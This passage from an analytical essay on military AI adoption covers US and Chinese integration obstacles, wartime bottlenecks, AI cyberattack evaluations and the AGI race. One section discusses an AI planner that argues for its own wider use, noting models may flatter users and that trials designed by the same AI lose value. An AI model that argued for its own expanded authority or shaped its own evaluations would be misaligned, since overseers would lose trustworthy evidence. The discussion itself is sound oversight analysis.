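Steckler adds that American missiles have guided themselves to selected targets for decades, so only the weapons' low price and large number are new. This matters because a poor army can now put guidance on weapons it expects to lose by the thousand. But Russian drones have carried the same Nvidia computers as Ukrainian ones, and the gain in accuracy has not ended the war.

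### How large a change this already is

People who think AI has already changed war a great deal can point out that few military technologies save so much labour so soon. Maven went from an experiment in 2017 to the centre of a major air campaign in nine years, faster than laser-guided bombs became central to American bombing plans. CSET thinks similar software could bring comparable gains to ammunition supply. Judging targeting software by whether the president chose a winnable war would also be unfair. The United States dropped enormous numbers of bombs on Vietnam without winning, but that does not show that the aircraft did not work.

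Sceptics accept the gains in speed but doubt that they amount to a transformation. Steckler writes that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes without changing the nature of how America fights. The Iran campaign still consisted of aircraft dropping bombs on a list of targets, though the staff work was much faster. The evidence from Iran fits Steckler's description better than it fits a transformation, but his description would become less convincing if the time saved on staff work began to change how the Pentagon organises its headquarters and plans its flights.

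The Iran war may also be a poor guide to a war with a stronger country. Such an enemy would have many more ships, launchers and command posts to attack, and they would keep moving, so the ability to process 5,000 targets a day would be more useful. After the first week, American aircraft could fly over Iran and drop cheap bombs, but a stronger country's air defences could prevent that. CSIS estimated in the spring that the United States had about 3,000 long-range Tomahawk missiles left, which would last about 14 hours at one missile per target and 5,000 targets a day.

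## Rival militaries and the pressure of war

Among stronger rivals, American planners worry most about China. An obstacle to military AI changes the balance between the United States and China only if it holds one back more than the other. Paul Scharre argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that which military first adopts an AI tool matters more than which country first develops it. He cites a study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the technology gap between the two sides averaged less than three years.

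China's progress is hard to judge from outside because its armed forces, the PLA, have not fought a war since 1979, and researchers rely heavily on PLA journals, newspapers and purchase notices. Partly for this reason, SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a German study, offers only approximate answers.

### Data, experience and command

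CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Some wrote that the PLA still kept some data on paper and that its services had trouble sharing data. Others worried that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them might behave differently in a war. Most thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

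American officers make similar complaints about their data, but they have recent recordings from fighting the Houthis and Iran, and Ukraine has opened its drone footage to allies. This advantage is limited because none of that data comes from a war against a navy and air force like China's. The Chinese articles are also old by the standards of AI, and researchers who describe a gap may be hoping for funding to fill it.

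American AI may help China fill some of the gaps in its training data. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A stronger model can supply worked examples to train a weaker one, but not recordings of how an American destroyer behaves under attack.

Command is probably a more serious weakness. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) warn that the two could disagree or react slowly in combat, although party leaders value the arrangement because it keeps the army under their control. They also expect the PLA to struggle with joint operations, in which the services fight together, and with striking targets not planned in advance. Software like Maven could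 help with such targets, but only if the services shared their data and commanders could act on it quickly. Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance studies that focus on China's strengths, and they acknowledge that the PLA has improved in almost every area.

Purges have made the problem worse at the top. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two leaders of the armed forces with substantial operational experience. This left only two members on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces (Lim, 2026, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). One is Xi Jinping, and the other is a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field.

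How much the purges would affect the fighting is less clear. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) predicts that the latest purge will hinder large joint operations but hardly affect ordinary units. According to Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026), the Pentagon's latest report on China, the *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), concluded that the PLA was still progressing towards its 2027 goals for a war over Taiwan despite earlier purges. But the Pentagon report came out a month before the ministry announced the investigations of Zhang and Liu.

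Distrust of officers also affects what China wants from AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found PLA requests for software that helps commanders make decisions, and they think the PLA wants it partly to make up for its officers' weak judgment. An inexperienced staff could gain more from such software than an experienced one. However, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick suspects that centralised decision-making will limit its value, since a commander who must wait for Beijing's permission gains little from having a plan an hour sooner. Timothy Heath argues more broadly, in a paper described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall*, that promoting officers for loyalty and centralising command make an army less effective.

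China's official statements favor keeping human approval, although some people fear that China will drop it to gain speed. Lim used keyword searches of the PLA's official newspaper to find articles in which a human commander has the final say over AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. Because the newspaper is official, these counts are good evidence of the policy the PLA endorses in public but weak evidence of what it would do in a war.

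### Buying from civilian firms

China seems to buy small AI projects quickly. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and many gave suppliers only three to six months to finish the work. Funding alone took 22 months for the imagined American resupply tool, though the comparison is unfair to the Pentagon because many of the Chinese requests were for small experiments and none was for a major weapon. American officers who already have research money can also get a prototype within months.

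*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. Among the 338 organisations that won at least two, firms with no declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The contracts with published prices averaged only about $256,000. Many PLA requests exclude firms less than three years old, which keeps out some of the most inventive suppliers.

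These records indicate what the PLA wanted and whom it paid, but not whether the software worked or troops adopted it. The PLA could have as many stalled pilot projects as the Pentagon without outsiders knowing.

The PLA is at least testing the leading Chinese models. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a congressional report that describes cyber training with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and experiments with other commercial models on isolated military networks. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models, so the PLA can install one without the company's consent. This makes the PLA less likely to face a dispute like the one that led the Pentagon to spend seven months replacing Claude.

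### Chips and factories

The United States has a clear advantage in advanced chips. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA had requested chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and Chinese models trained on American hardware. Pentagon officials wrote that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025), and Scharre puts the remaining gap at a few months. He thinks Chinese companies keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models. That doesn't give them more computing power, which a military needs a lot of to use AI widely. If a war increased the PLA's demand as sharply as the Iran campaign increased Maven's, a chip shortage could force the PLA to ration its best models.

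This advantage depends partly on export policy. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, though no chips had arrived by April. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick use the PLA's purchase records to argue for tighter limits.

China has the advantage in drones, which depend on large numbers of cheaper, older chips for flight control, radio and sensors. Steckler writes that China is on track to control the world market for these chips. Chinese companies have more than 80% of the global market for commercial drones and 90% of the American one, and the United States relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told him that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because weapons makers cannot freely use Chinese parts.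 That figure comes from a single company, but even a tenfold difference would be a serious handicap in a war that uses up thousands of drones a day.

China's factories should therefore make the last steps easier once the country has software good enough to use in weapons. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. Larger numbers can make up for much lower quality. Under Lanchester's square law, a side with three times as many drones would win even if each enemy drone were eight times as effective.

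This advantage could shrink because a large civilian drone industry does not provide trained military crews, and corruption may spoil some of what the factories make. Jones and colleagues warn of defective weapons, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. False records would also be bad training data, as the US Army found with its bulldozers.

### Which obstacles fall in a major war

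If the United States fights a major war against an equal, Steckler expects political obstacles to be among the first to fall and purchasing delays to shrink soon afterwards. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the government set up the War Production Board within weeks and gave it sweeping power over industry. In such a war, officers would cling to familiar equipment until early setbacks changed their minds. Testing would speed up, but commanders would still refuse equipment that put their own troops at unacceptable risk. Shortages of components, high labour costs and the work of fitting new tools into units would last much longer.

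Ukraine's experience fits this forecast well. Its leaders at first dismissed small attack drones, and later fibre-optic ones, as low-tech, but gave way when frontline troops demanded them. Ukraine cut approval times to as little as two weeks and now makes about four million drones a year. Yet it still depends on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them. Engineers spend hours getting new AI software to work on handmade and 3D-printed drones, and Ukrainian units sometimes jam or shoot down their own side's aircraft. Ukraine can also still buy Chinese parts, and its factory workers earn about a tenth of American wages, two advantages the United States would lack in a war with China.

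The war in Iraq shows that urgent need at the front may not be enough to speed up procurement. Troops asked for mine-resistant vehicles to protect them against roadside bombs, but by Steckler's account, hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of delays of several years. Once Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the problem a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half, according to Scharre. That pace suggests that factories had not been the main obstacle. The case supports Steckler's view that bureaucratic delay can shrink quickly, but it did so only after four years of war and the intervention of a determined secretary. Such an intervention would help less with a shortage of drones whose motors and batteries come from the enemy.

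The B-29 bomber illustrates the danger of hurrying. The United States rushed it into production during the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. Crews discovered some of the engine faults on missions, rather than test pilots finding them beforehand. The rush may still have been worthwhile, because the B-29 went on to do most of the bombing of Japan. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered that war, and it might not have as long next time.

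Ukraine's F-16s are the best evidence that training and integration take time even in a war for survival. The aircraft had been in service elsewhere for decades, so it needed no further development, yet Ukraine waited 15 months for the first jets and needed several more months to use them consistently. Some of the wait was for deliveries, so training alone took less time than this. A new AI tool on a headquarters computer should also be much quicker to learn than a fighter jet.

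War would probably speed up American budgeting and contracting more than China's, because the American process has more delay to remove. The American shortage of drone parts would still take years to fix. China would gain the combat experience it now lacks, though nobody knows whether a war would make Xi trust his commanders more or less. In a short war, both sides would mostly fight with what they had already built and practised with. A long war would give the United States time to fix its procedures, but it would also give China longer to benefit from its manufacturing capacity.

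### Newcomers with little to reorganise

A small state or armed group may adopt cheap AI faster than either great power. Scharre expects every military and armed group to gain access to tools like those the United States used in Iran, because commercial companies make them and they spread quickly. In Horowitz's terms, a newcomer faces a low financial hurdle because the software is cheap, and a low organisational hurdle because adoption threatens few established careers. An armed group buying its first drones has no pilots to protect, whereas Scharre argues that the US Navy turned its planned carrier drone into a tanker to protect pilots' jobs.

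Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years with drone boats and missiles. Iran fired more than 4,400 drones during the 39-day campaign in early 2026. A Shahed costs at most about $35,000, while the Patriot missile that may shoot it down costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much.

These examples are better evidence of the value of cheap guided weapons than of AI, since most drones still have a remote pilot or follow a preset route. Newcomers can copy a model or a drone, but they can't easily copy the satellites, networks and years of data behind Maven. They will probably gain most where a small crew can use a cheap machine. Such machines are often enough to make a great power's operations very costly, but they did not protect Iran from 13,000 American strikes.

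The table compares the United States with China and adds newcomers where they have a clear advantage. The entries on China's command and purchasing are the least certain.

| Obstacle | Effect of a major war | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and purchasing rules | Removes most of the delay | China in peacetime, perhaps neither in war |
| Suppliers that object to military uses | Removes most objections | China |
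| Lack of combat data and experience | Supplies both, at a high cost | United States at first |
| Testing | Shortens it | Unclear |
| Attachment to old equipment and roles | Weakens it after early setbacks | Newcomers |
| Political control of commanders | Unclear | United States |
| Joint command | Improves it slowly | United States |
| Shortage of advanced AI chips | Does not remove it | United States |
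| Shortage of drone parts and factories | Does not remove it for years | China |
| Training and fitting tools into units | Shortens it, often to months | Newcomers for simple weapons, otherwise unclear |

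## Whether superhuman AI could remove the bottlenecks

A major war would remove some obstacles by making people willing to take more risks. Superhuman AI might remove some in peacetime by doing the integration work itself, or by finding ways to fight that need less of it. How much AI could reduce these obstacles is the main point of disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, and the AI Futures Project, which expects it to spread fast.

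### Slow institutions or bold adopters

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products into use. They argue that diffusion is limited by how fast people and institutions can change, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use.

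The AI Futures Project thinks bold adopters matter more than careful ones, and gives the chatbot Grok as an example. After an untested update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned. The group also notes that the Pentagon signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the group's fast-moving scenario. However, the Pentagon's later break with Anthropic showed that a contract is only an early step toward adoption.

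In war, units that rush to adopt AI will speed up adoption elsewhere only if the results are good. Other brigades will copy one that skips its trials and wins, but they will probably test for longer if its drones attack friendly troops. Rushing a cheap drone into service, as in Ukraine, risks little, but a bad update to an air-defence system could cause it to shoot down an airliner.

The two sides have moved slightly closer. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project expects such self-improvement within two to ten years of 2025. But Narayanan also thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and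 Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) treats the arrival of superintelligence and the rapid transformation of the world as separate predictions. Someone could therefore expect superhuman AI by 2030 and still doubt that armies would change much by 2035. Whether armies would change much depends on which obstacles the AI could overcome.

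| Obstacle | What superhuman AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered or badly labelled data | Convert, label and check it | Collecting what nobody recorded |
| Software that doesn't fit a unit's systems | Write the missing code | Permission to change those systems |
| Requirements and contracts | Draft them in hours | A vote on the money |
| Testing | Design trials and predict failures | Live trials |
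| Production | Design simpler weapons and better factories | Building the factories and obtaining materials |
| Training | Tutor crews and simplify controls | Practising together |
| Approval of strikes | Gather and check the evidence | A commander's decision |
| Sharing with allies | Sort and label the data | Each government's consent |

### Work that AI could do itself

Superhuman AI would probably help most with software integration. A very capable coding model could adapt software to each of thousands of machines at once, even Ukraine's handmade drones. It could also read a system's code, identify the conditions in which it is likely to fail and build simulations of them, so that testers could reserve live trials for the most doubtful cases.

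Faster paperwork would help less, because a tool like the Army's resupply planner would still have to wait for Congress to provide the money.

Software security is an early example of AI doing one part of a job much faster than people can do the rest. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives researchers and companies its most capable models to find software flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November 2026. The public ledger listed 5,276 of them as genuine and distinct. The software's maintainers had fixed 217, or about 0.6% of the possible flaws, and had received reports of another 4,866.

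The gap between findings and fixes was growing. VulnCheck, the security firm that analysed the ledger, counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidates but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

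Better AI would remove some of this backlog. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. A more accurate model would have wasted less of his time and could have sent him a tested repair with each report.

The figure of 217 also understates how useful the project is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Companies that control their own code seem to have moved much faster. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its project as a success, but the contrast makes sense because Oracle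 can check and change its own code, while an outsider has to wait for a maintainer. A military that owns its software could fix flaws the way Oracle does, but one that rents software from ten suppliers would often have to wait for them.

### Work that AI could shorten but not skip

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI in Science* that the bottleneck in science is moving towards physical experiments and checking. They drew partly on a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

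These are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer backlog does not mean fewer discoveries. A laboratory that can run two experiments a week gains from having 100 ideas instead of ten if AI helps it pick the best two. A missile range would similarly gain from having more designs to choose from, though it could still fire only a limited number of missiles a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars to argue that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. They say the cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand driving on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. It attributes the delay to the amount of data current AI needs, and sees no reason why future AI should need as much.

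That is a good reply about learning, but a weaker one about proving reliability. Even if an AI learned to identify enemy aircraft from ten examples, testers who assumed nothing about its reliability would still need hundreds of successful trials to show that it rarely fails. An examiner can license a teenager after a short drive partly because people have more than a century of experience with human drivers, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of AI. Superhuman AI might reduce the number of trials by proving mathematically that parts of its software cannot fail in certain ways, but such a proof would not show how a camera will perform in smoke.

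Production also takes time, however good the design is. If AI helped the Tomahawk's manufacturer triple its output, replacing the missiles fired at Iran by the end of March would still take more than three years, down from ten, plus the time needed to expand the factory. AI might do better by designing a simpler missile that ordinary factories could make from common parts. The AI Futures Project doesn't think the barriers in factories are insurmountable, especially with AI's help.

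AI could reduce training most by cutting the number of people who need it. Every new drone pilot has to learn from scratch, but once software has learned the same skill, engineers can copy it to 10,000 drones. Commanders would still need exercises with other units to learn what those drones do well and when to hold them back.

### Authority and consent

Some obstacles exist because a person or government has the right to say no. The AI Futures Project expects that laboratories with superintelligence could use it for "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". An AI might identify every rule that an official can already waive, draft replacements and answer objections the same day.

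Superhuman AI would help most where confusion or overwork causes delays. For example, it could sort through the classification rules that keep CJADC2 data from allies and propose changes, although someone with authority would still have to approve them.

A better memo from a superhuman AI may change nothing when people want different things. It would probably not have persuaded Congress to retire the Global Hawk or settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. France might gain more from an American system with superhuman AI than from today's Maven, but would also have more reason to fear depending on it. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

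An AI might still change minds by finding a compromise that nobody had thought of. For example, it could design a version of Maven that France could inspect, run on its own computers and keep using without American help. But France would have to believe the design worked as promised, and the United States would have to agree to give up control.

### An AI that argues for its own wider use

A military may be right not to trust an AI that recommends giving AI more work. The AI's supplier profits from wider use, and training may have taught the model to give answers that please its users. A more capable model could also produce more persuasive arguments for a wrong conclusion.

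Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that an AI planner is safe enough for wider use. If the planner would recommend itself whether or not it was safe, its recommendation should leave their estimate at 90%. An independent trial tells them much more. If 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass the trial, a pass should raise the estimate to about 99%:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.10} \approx 0.99$$

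The officials lose the benefit of this evidence if the same AI designs the trial, runs the simulation and writes up the results. A second AI from another company could check its work, but both models may have learned from similar data and miss the same errors. The deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent testing office could therefore slow adoption in the long run, because fewer people could give commanders good reasons to trust a new system.

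Officials can still accept the AI's advice about its own use when they can check it more easily than they could have produced it. For instance, a clerk needs only an afternoon to check the AI's claim that two offices review the same form. Before accepting a claim that human review of strikes no longer prevents any mistakes, officials should ask for a trial in which reviewers check a random sample of the AI's targets against new photographs.

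A military that refuses to trust its AI will have lost time needlessly if a rival gives its own AI more authority and that AI turns out to be reliable. But wrongly trusting the AI could be harder to reverse, especially if the military has already cut the staff who used to do the work.

### How 60 months could become 44, 26 or 12

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the steps that AI cannot do alone. Suppose a new system takes 24 months of budgeting, then 12 months each of engineering, testing and training. AI makes engineering and half of the testing ten times faster, but the rest of the testing consists of live trials that take as long as before.

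| Months spent on each step | Budgeting | Engineering | Testing | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Faster budgeting without AI | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 42 |
| AI speeds up engineering and half of testing | 24 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 12 | About 44 |
| AI and faster budgeting | 6 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 12 | About 26 |
| AI also speeds up budgeting and training | 1 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 3 | About 12 |

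In this example, budget reform alone saves slightly more time than AI alone. The speed-up formula implies that the process would still take 42 months even if AI did its share instantly. AI saves about 16 months with or without budget reform, which is 27% of a 60-month process but 39% of a 42-month one. A military that expects much better AI therefore has more reason to fix its budgeting, because budgeting will otherwise take up most of the wait.

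Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the 44-month row, because in it AI does its own work very quickly while institutions stay the same. The last row is closer to what the AI Futures Project expects. Reaching that total would require legislators to approve money within a month and troops to learn in three months what used to take a year. The six months of live trials would then make up about half of the total.

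### Building a new force beside the old one

A government could leave most of its existing forces alone and build a separate force around AI. It could use one data format from the beginning, and it would have no pilots or tank crews whose careers depended on older equipment. The United States took a similar approach with the atomic bomb.

A force of this kind could be cheap to start. At $35,000 each, the top price of a Shahed, 10,000 drones would cost $350 million, or about 0.035% of annual US defence spending. Launch sites, communications and maintenance would add a lot, but the total could still be small compared with the cost of re-equipping the whole army.

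In the 60-month example, a new force could train its few operators during the trials, because it would not have to take existing units away from other duties. If its leaders also found money within six months, the total would fall from about 26 months to about 19. Otherwise, the new force would still have to wait for Congress to provide the money.

The new force would also have to work with the old one. Adding 10,000 drones would make friendly fire more common unless both forces shared maps and identification signals. The older services would probably resist losing money to it. A government might also hesitate to create an armed force that a few people could direct without needing many soldiers to cooperate, since soldiers can check their leaders by refusing unlawful orders.

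A new force would be most useful for tasks it can do largely alone, such as destroying ships in a defined area of sea. It would be less useful for taking a city, which would require coordinating with infantry street by street. Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command will be an early test of whether a separate organisation can move faster.

### Attacking through networks

Militaries can use AI in cyberspace with much less integration. A model that carries out cyberattacks can run in a data centre in the attacker's own country, so it doesn't need a factory-built body or a battery. A small team can supervise it, and engineers can start 1,000 copies if they have enough computing power.

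The evidence that AI can do this work has become much stronger during 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected simulated network in every run they completed. The designers had not planted a way in, and no human helped the models.

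*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing this network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 straight successes rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 22% on this network.

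A real military network would be harder to attack than the test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version, though a government could probably arrange the same for its own use. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of one set of hard challenges but none of the "Elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Some military systems are also isolated from other networks, like the computers that Stuxnet attacked.

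Slow integration can make such attacks more effective. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to confirm each flaw, repair it and get every user to install the repair. If AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them, as the Glasswing ledger suggests for open-source software, the attacker has more time to use each one. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded to the December test by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Defenders that control their own systems can also use AI to find and repair flaws quickly, so the attacker's advantage may not last.

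The attacker may not keep its lead over other attackers either. In 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, and the gap later narrowed. The institute cautioned that this did not show whether downloadable models would match the larger jumps that leading models made in 2026.

Breaking into a network is also only part of a military operation. Political leaders have to approve the attack, and they may refuse if the malicious software could spread to hospitals or an ally. They may also want to save a flaw for a bigger crisis, because the enemy can repair it once someone has used it. An attack to steal plans or disrupt factories may need no other forces. But if the aim is to switch off an enemy's radar for 20 minutes, aircraft have to be ready to fly through while it is off, so the cyber team has to work within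 the same 72-hour planning cycle as everyone else.

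## What slow integration implies for the race to AGI

An equal delay on both sides doesn't change the balance between them, so slow integration alone doesn't support the conclusion sceptics sometimes draw from it, that it matters little who builds AGI first.

### The argument for racing

In 2024 a US commission on China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The best-known case for such a race is *Situational Awareness*, published the same year by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He makes three main claims:

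1. Superhuman AI will give whoever has it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.
2. A lead of a few months could be enough.
3. A hostile government that got there first might use its advantage to conquer or dominate others.

He concludes that the United States must be first. He expects billions of automated scientists to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why people who hold this view think a small lead could grow. In their view, once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will improve it fastest, and the others will fall further behind.

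The argument also requires that the leader can turn its better AI into usable force before its rivals catch up or find a defence, a premise that gets much less attention. Slow integration calls this premise into question. Aschenbrenner points to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20- to 30-year lead in weapons destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. But the coalition had already fielded those weapons, and American crews had been dropping laser-guided bombs since 1968. The war is therefore good evidence for the military value of a lead in fielded weapons, but weak evidence for the value of a lead in laboratory research.

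Aschenbrenner accepts that "many frictions" could slow things down, but argues that robot factories would speed up production and that the first superhuman systems might be decisive even before anyone deployed them widely. For example, they might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, or guide a small swarm of drones that threatened to kill the enemy's leaders.

RAND's Jim Mitre described a similar danger, which he called a "wonder weapon," to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind. But he told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology has mattered more than achieving the breakthrough first. Both statements can be true, because being first matters most for a weapon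 that works almost as soon as someone invents it, while changes that spread through a whole military depend more on adoption.

### How long the leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader builds AGI in month 0 and the follower builds it *G* months later. The leader's fielding lag is *L* months and the follower's is *F*. The leader's forces are ready in month *L* and the follower's in month *G* + *F*, so the leader's period of advantage in the field is

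$$G + F - L$$

A negative result means that the follower fields first.

| Case | *G* | *L* | *F* | Leader's advantage in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both integrate quickly | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 months |
| Both integrate slowly | 9 | 60 | 60 | 9 months |
| The follower integrates faster | 9 | 60 | 48 | −3 months |
| The leader integrates faster | 9 | 42 | 60 | 27 months |
| The follower steals the model | 2 | 60 | 60 | 2 months |
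| The gap in AI doubles, but the follower integrates faster | 18 | 60 | 48 | 6 months |

If both sides take equally long to integrate advanced AI into their militaries, a leader who is nine months ahead keeps that nine-month advantage whether integration takes half a year or five years. Nine months could be long enough to win a war, since the Gulf War took about six weeks. Anyone who argues against racing because integration is slow therefore has to show that something else happens during the delay.

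The country that reaches AGI second might integrate it into its military faster. Nobody knows whether China would, because it has advantages in manufacturing and the United States has advantages in command and experience. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans win the race to AGI, expecting to put it to better use themselves.

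The follower might also steal the model. Secrets from the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could easily steal the secrets of AGI unless American laboratories become much more secure. A long delay in fielding gives spies more time to steal the model and to learn what the leader is building with it.

A growing gap in AI would help the leader. Engineers can often put a newer model into an existing system, so the relevant gap is the one between the two countries' models when their forces are ready. If that gap had doubled to 18 months by then, the leader would be six months ahead in deployed AI despite integrating more slowly. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling temporary leads from self-reinforcing ones. It concerns economic dominance, but a military planner would need to make the same distinction before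 choosing a row in the table.

The formula treats fielding as a single date, but in practice each use of AI has its own values of *L* and *F*.

### Defences built during the delay

The follower doesn't need AGI of its own if it can find a cheaper way to make the leader's weapon less effective. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, expects that almost any idea AGI produces would take time to field. He thinks defenders could use this time to disperse their launchers, build decoys and add backup communications.

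Suppose the follower learns about a new weapon in month 12 and needs 36 months to prepare a defence. The defence is ready in month 48, so if the leader fields the weapon in month 60, the weapon arrives too late to be decisive. If both sides could field it in 18 months, the leader would have it in month 18 and the follower in month 27. The leader would then have a nine-month advantage, with no defence ready during that time. A long lag can therefore hurt the leader even if it is the same for both sides, but this depends on the follower finding out early and guessing correctly what to defend against.

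Fearon's main objection to racing would apply even if integration were instant. He argues that AGI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have to find nearly every weapon at once, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into a port.

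Aschenbrenner disagrees, because he thinks better sensors could find the quietest submarines and millions of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces. Fearon replies that if we may imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it. Racing would also make little sense, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a fair objection to that way of arguing, though it doesn't show that the drones are impossible. But they would need factories and testing on an enormous scale, so this part of Aschenbrenner's case depends heavily on fast integration.

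Fearon's argument is less reassuring about territory that a nuclear state would not risk its own cities to defend. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. That would be a very large effect even if neither country could conquer the other.

### Competing in adoption

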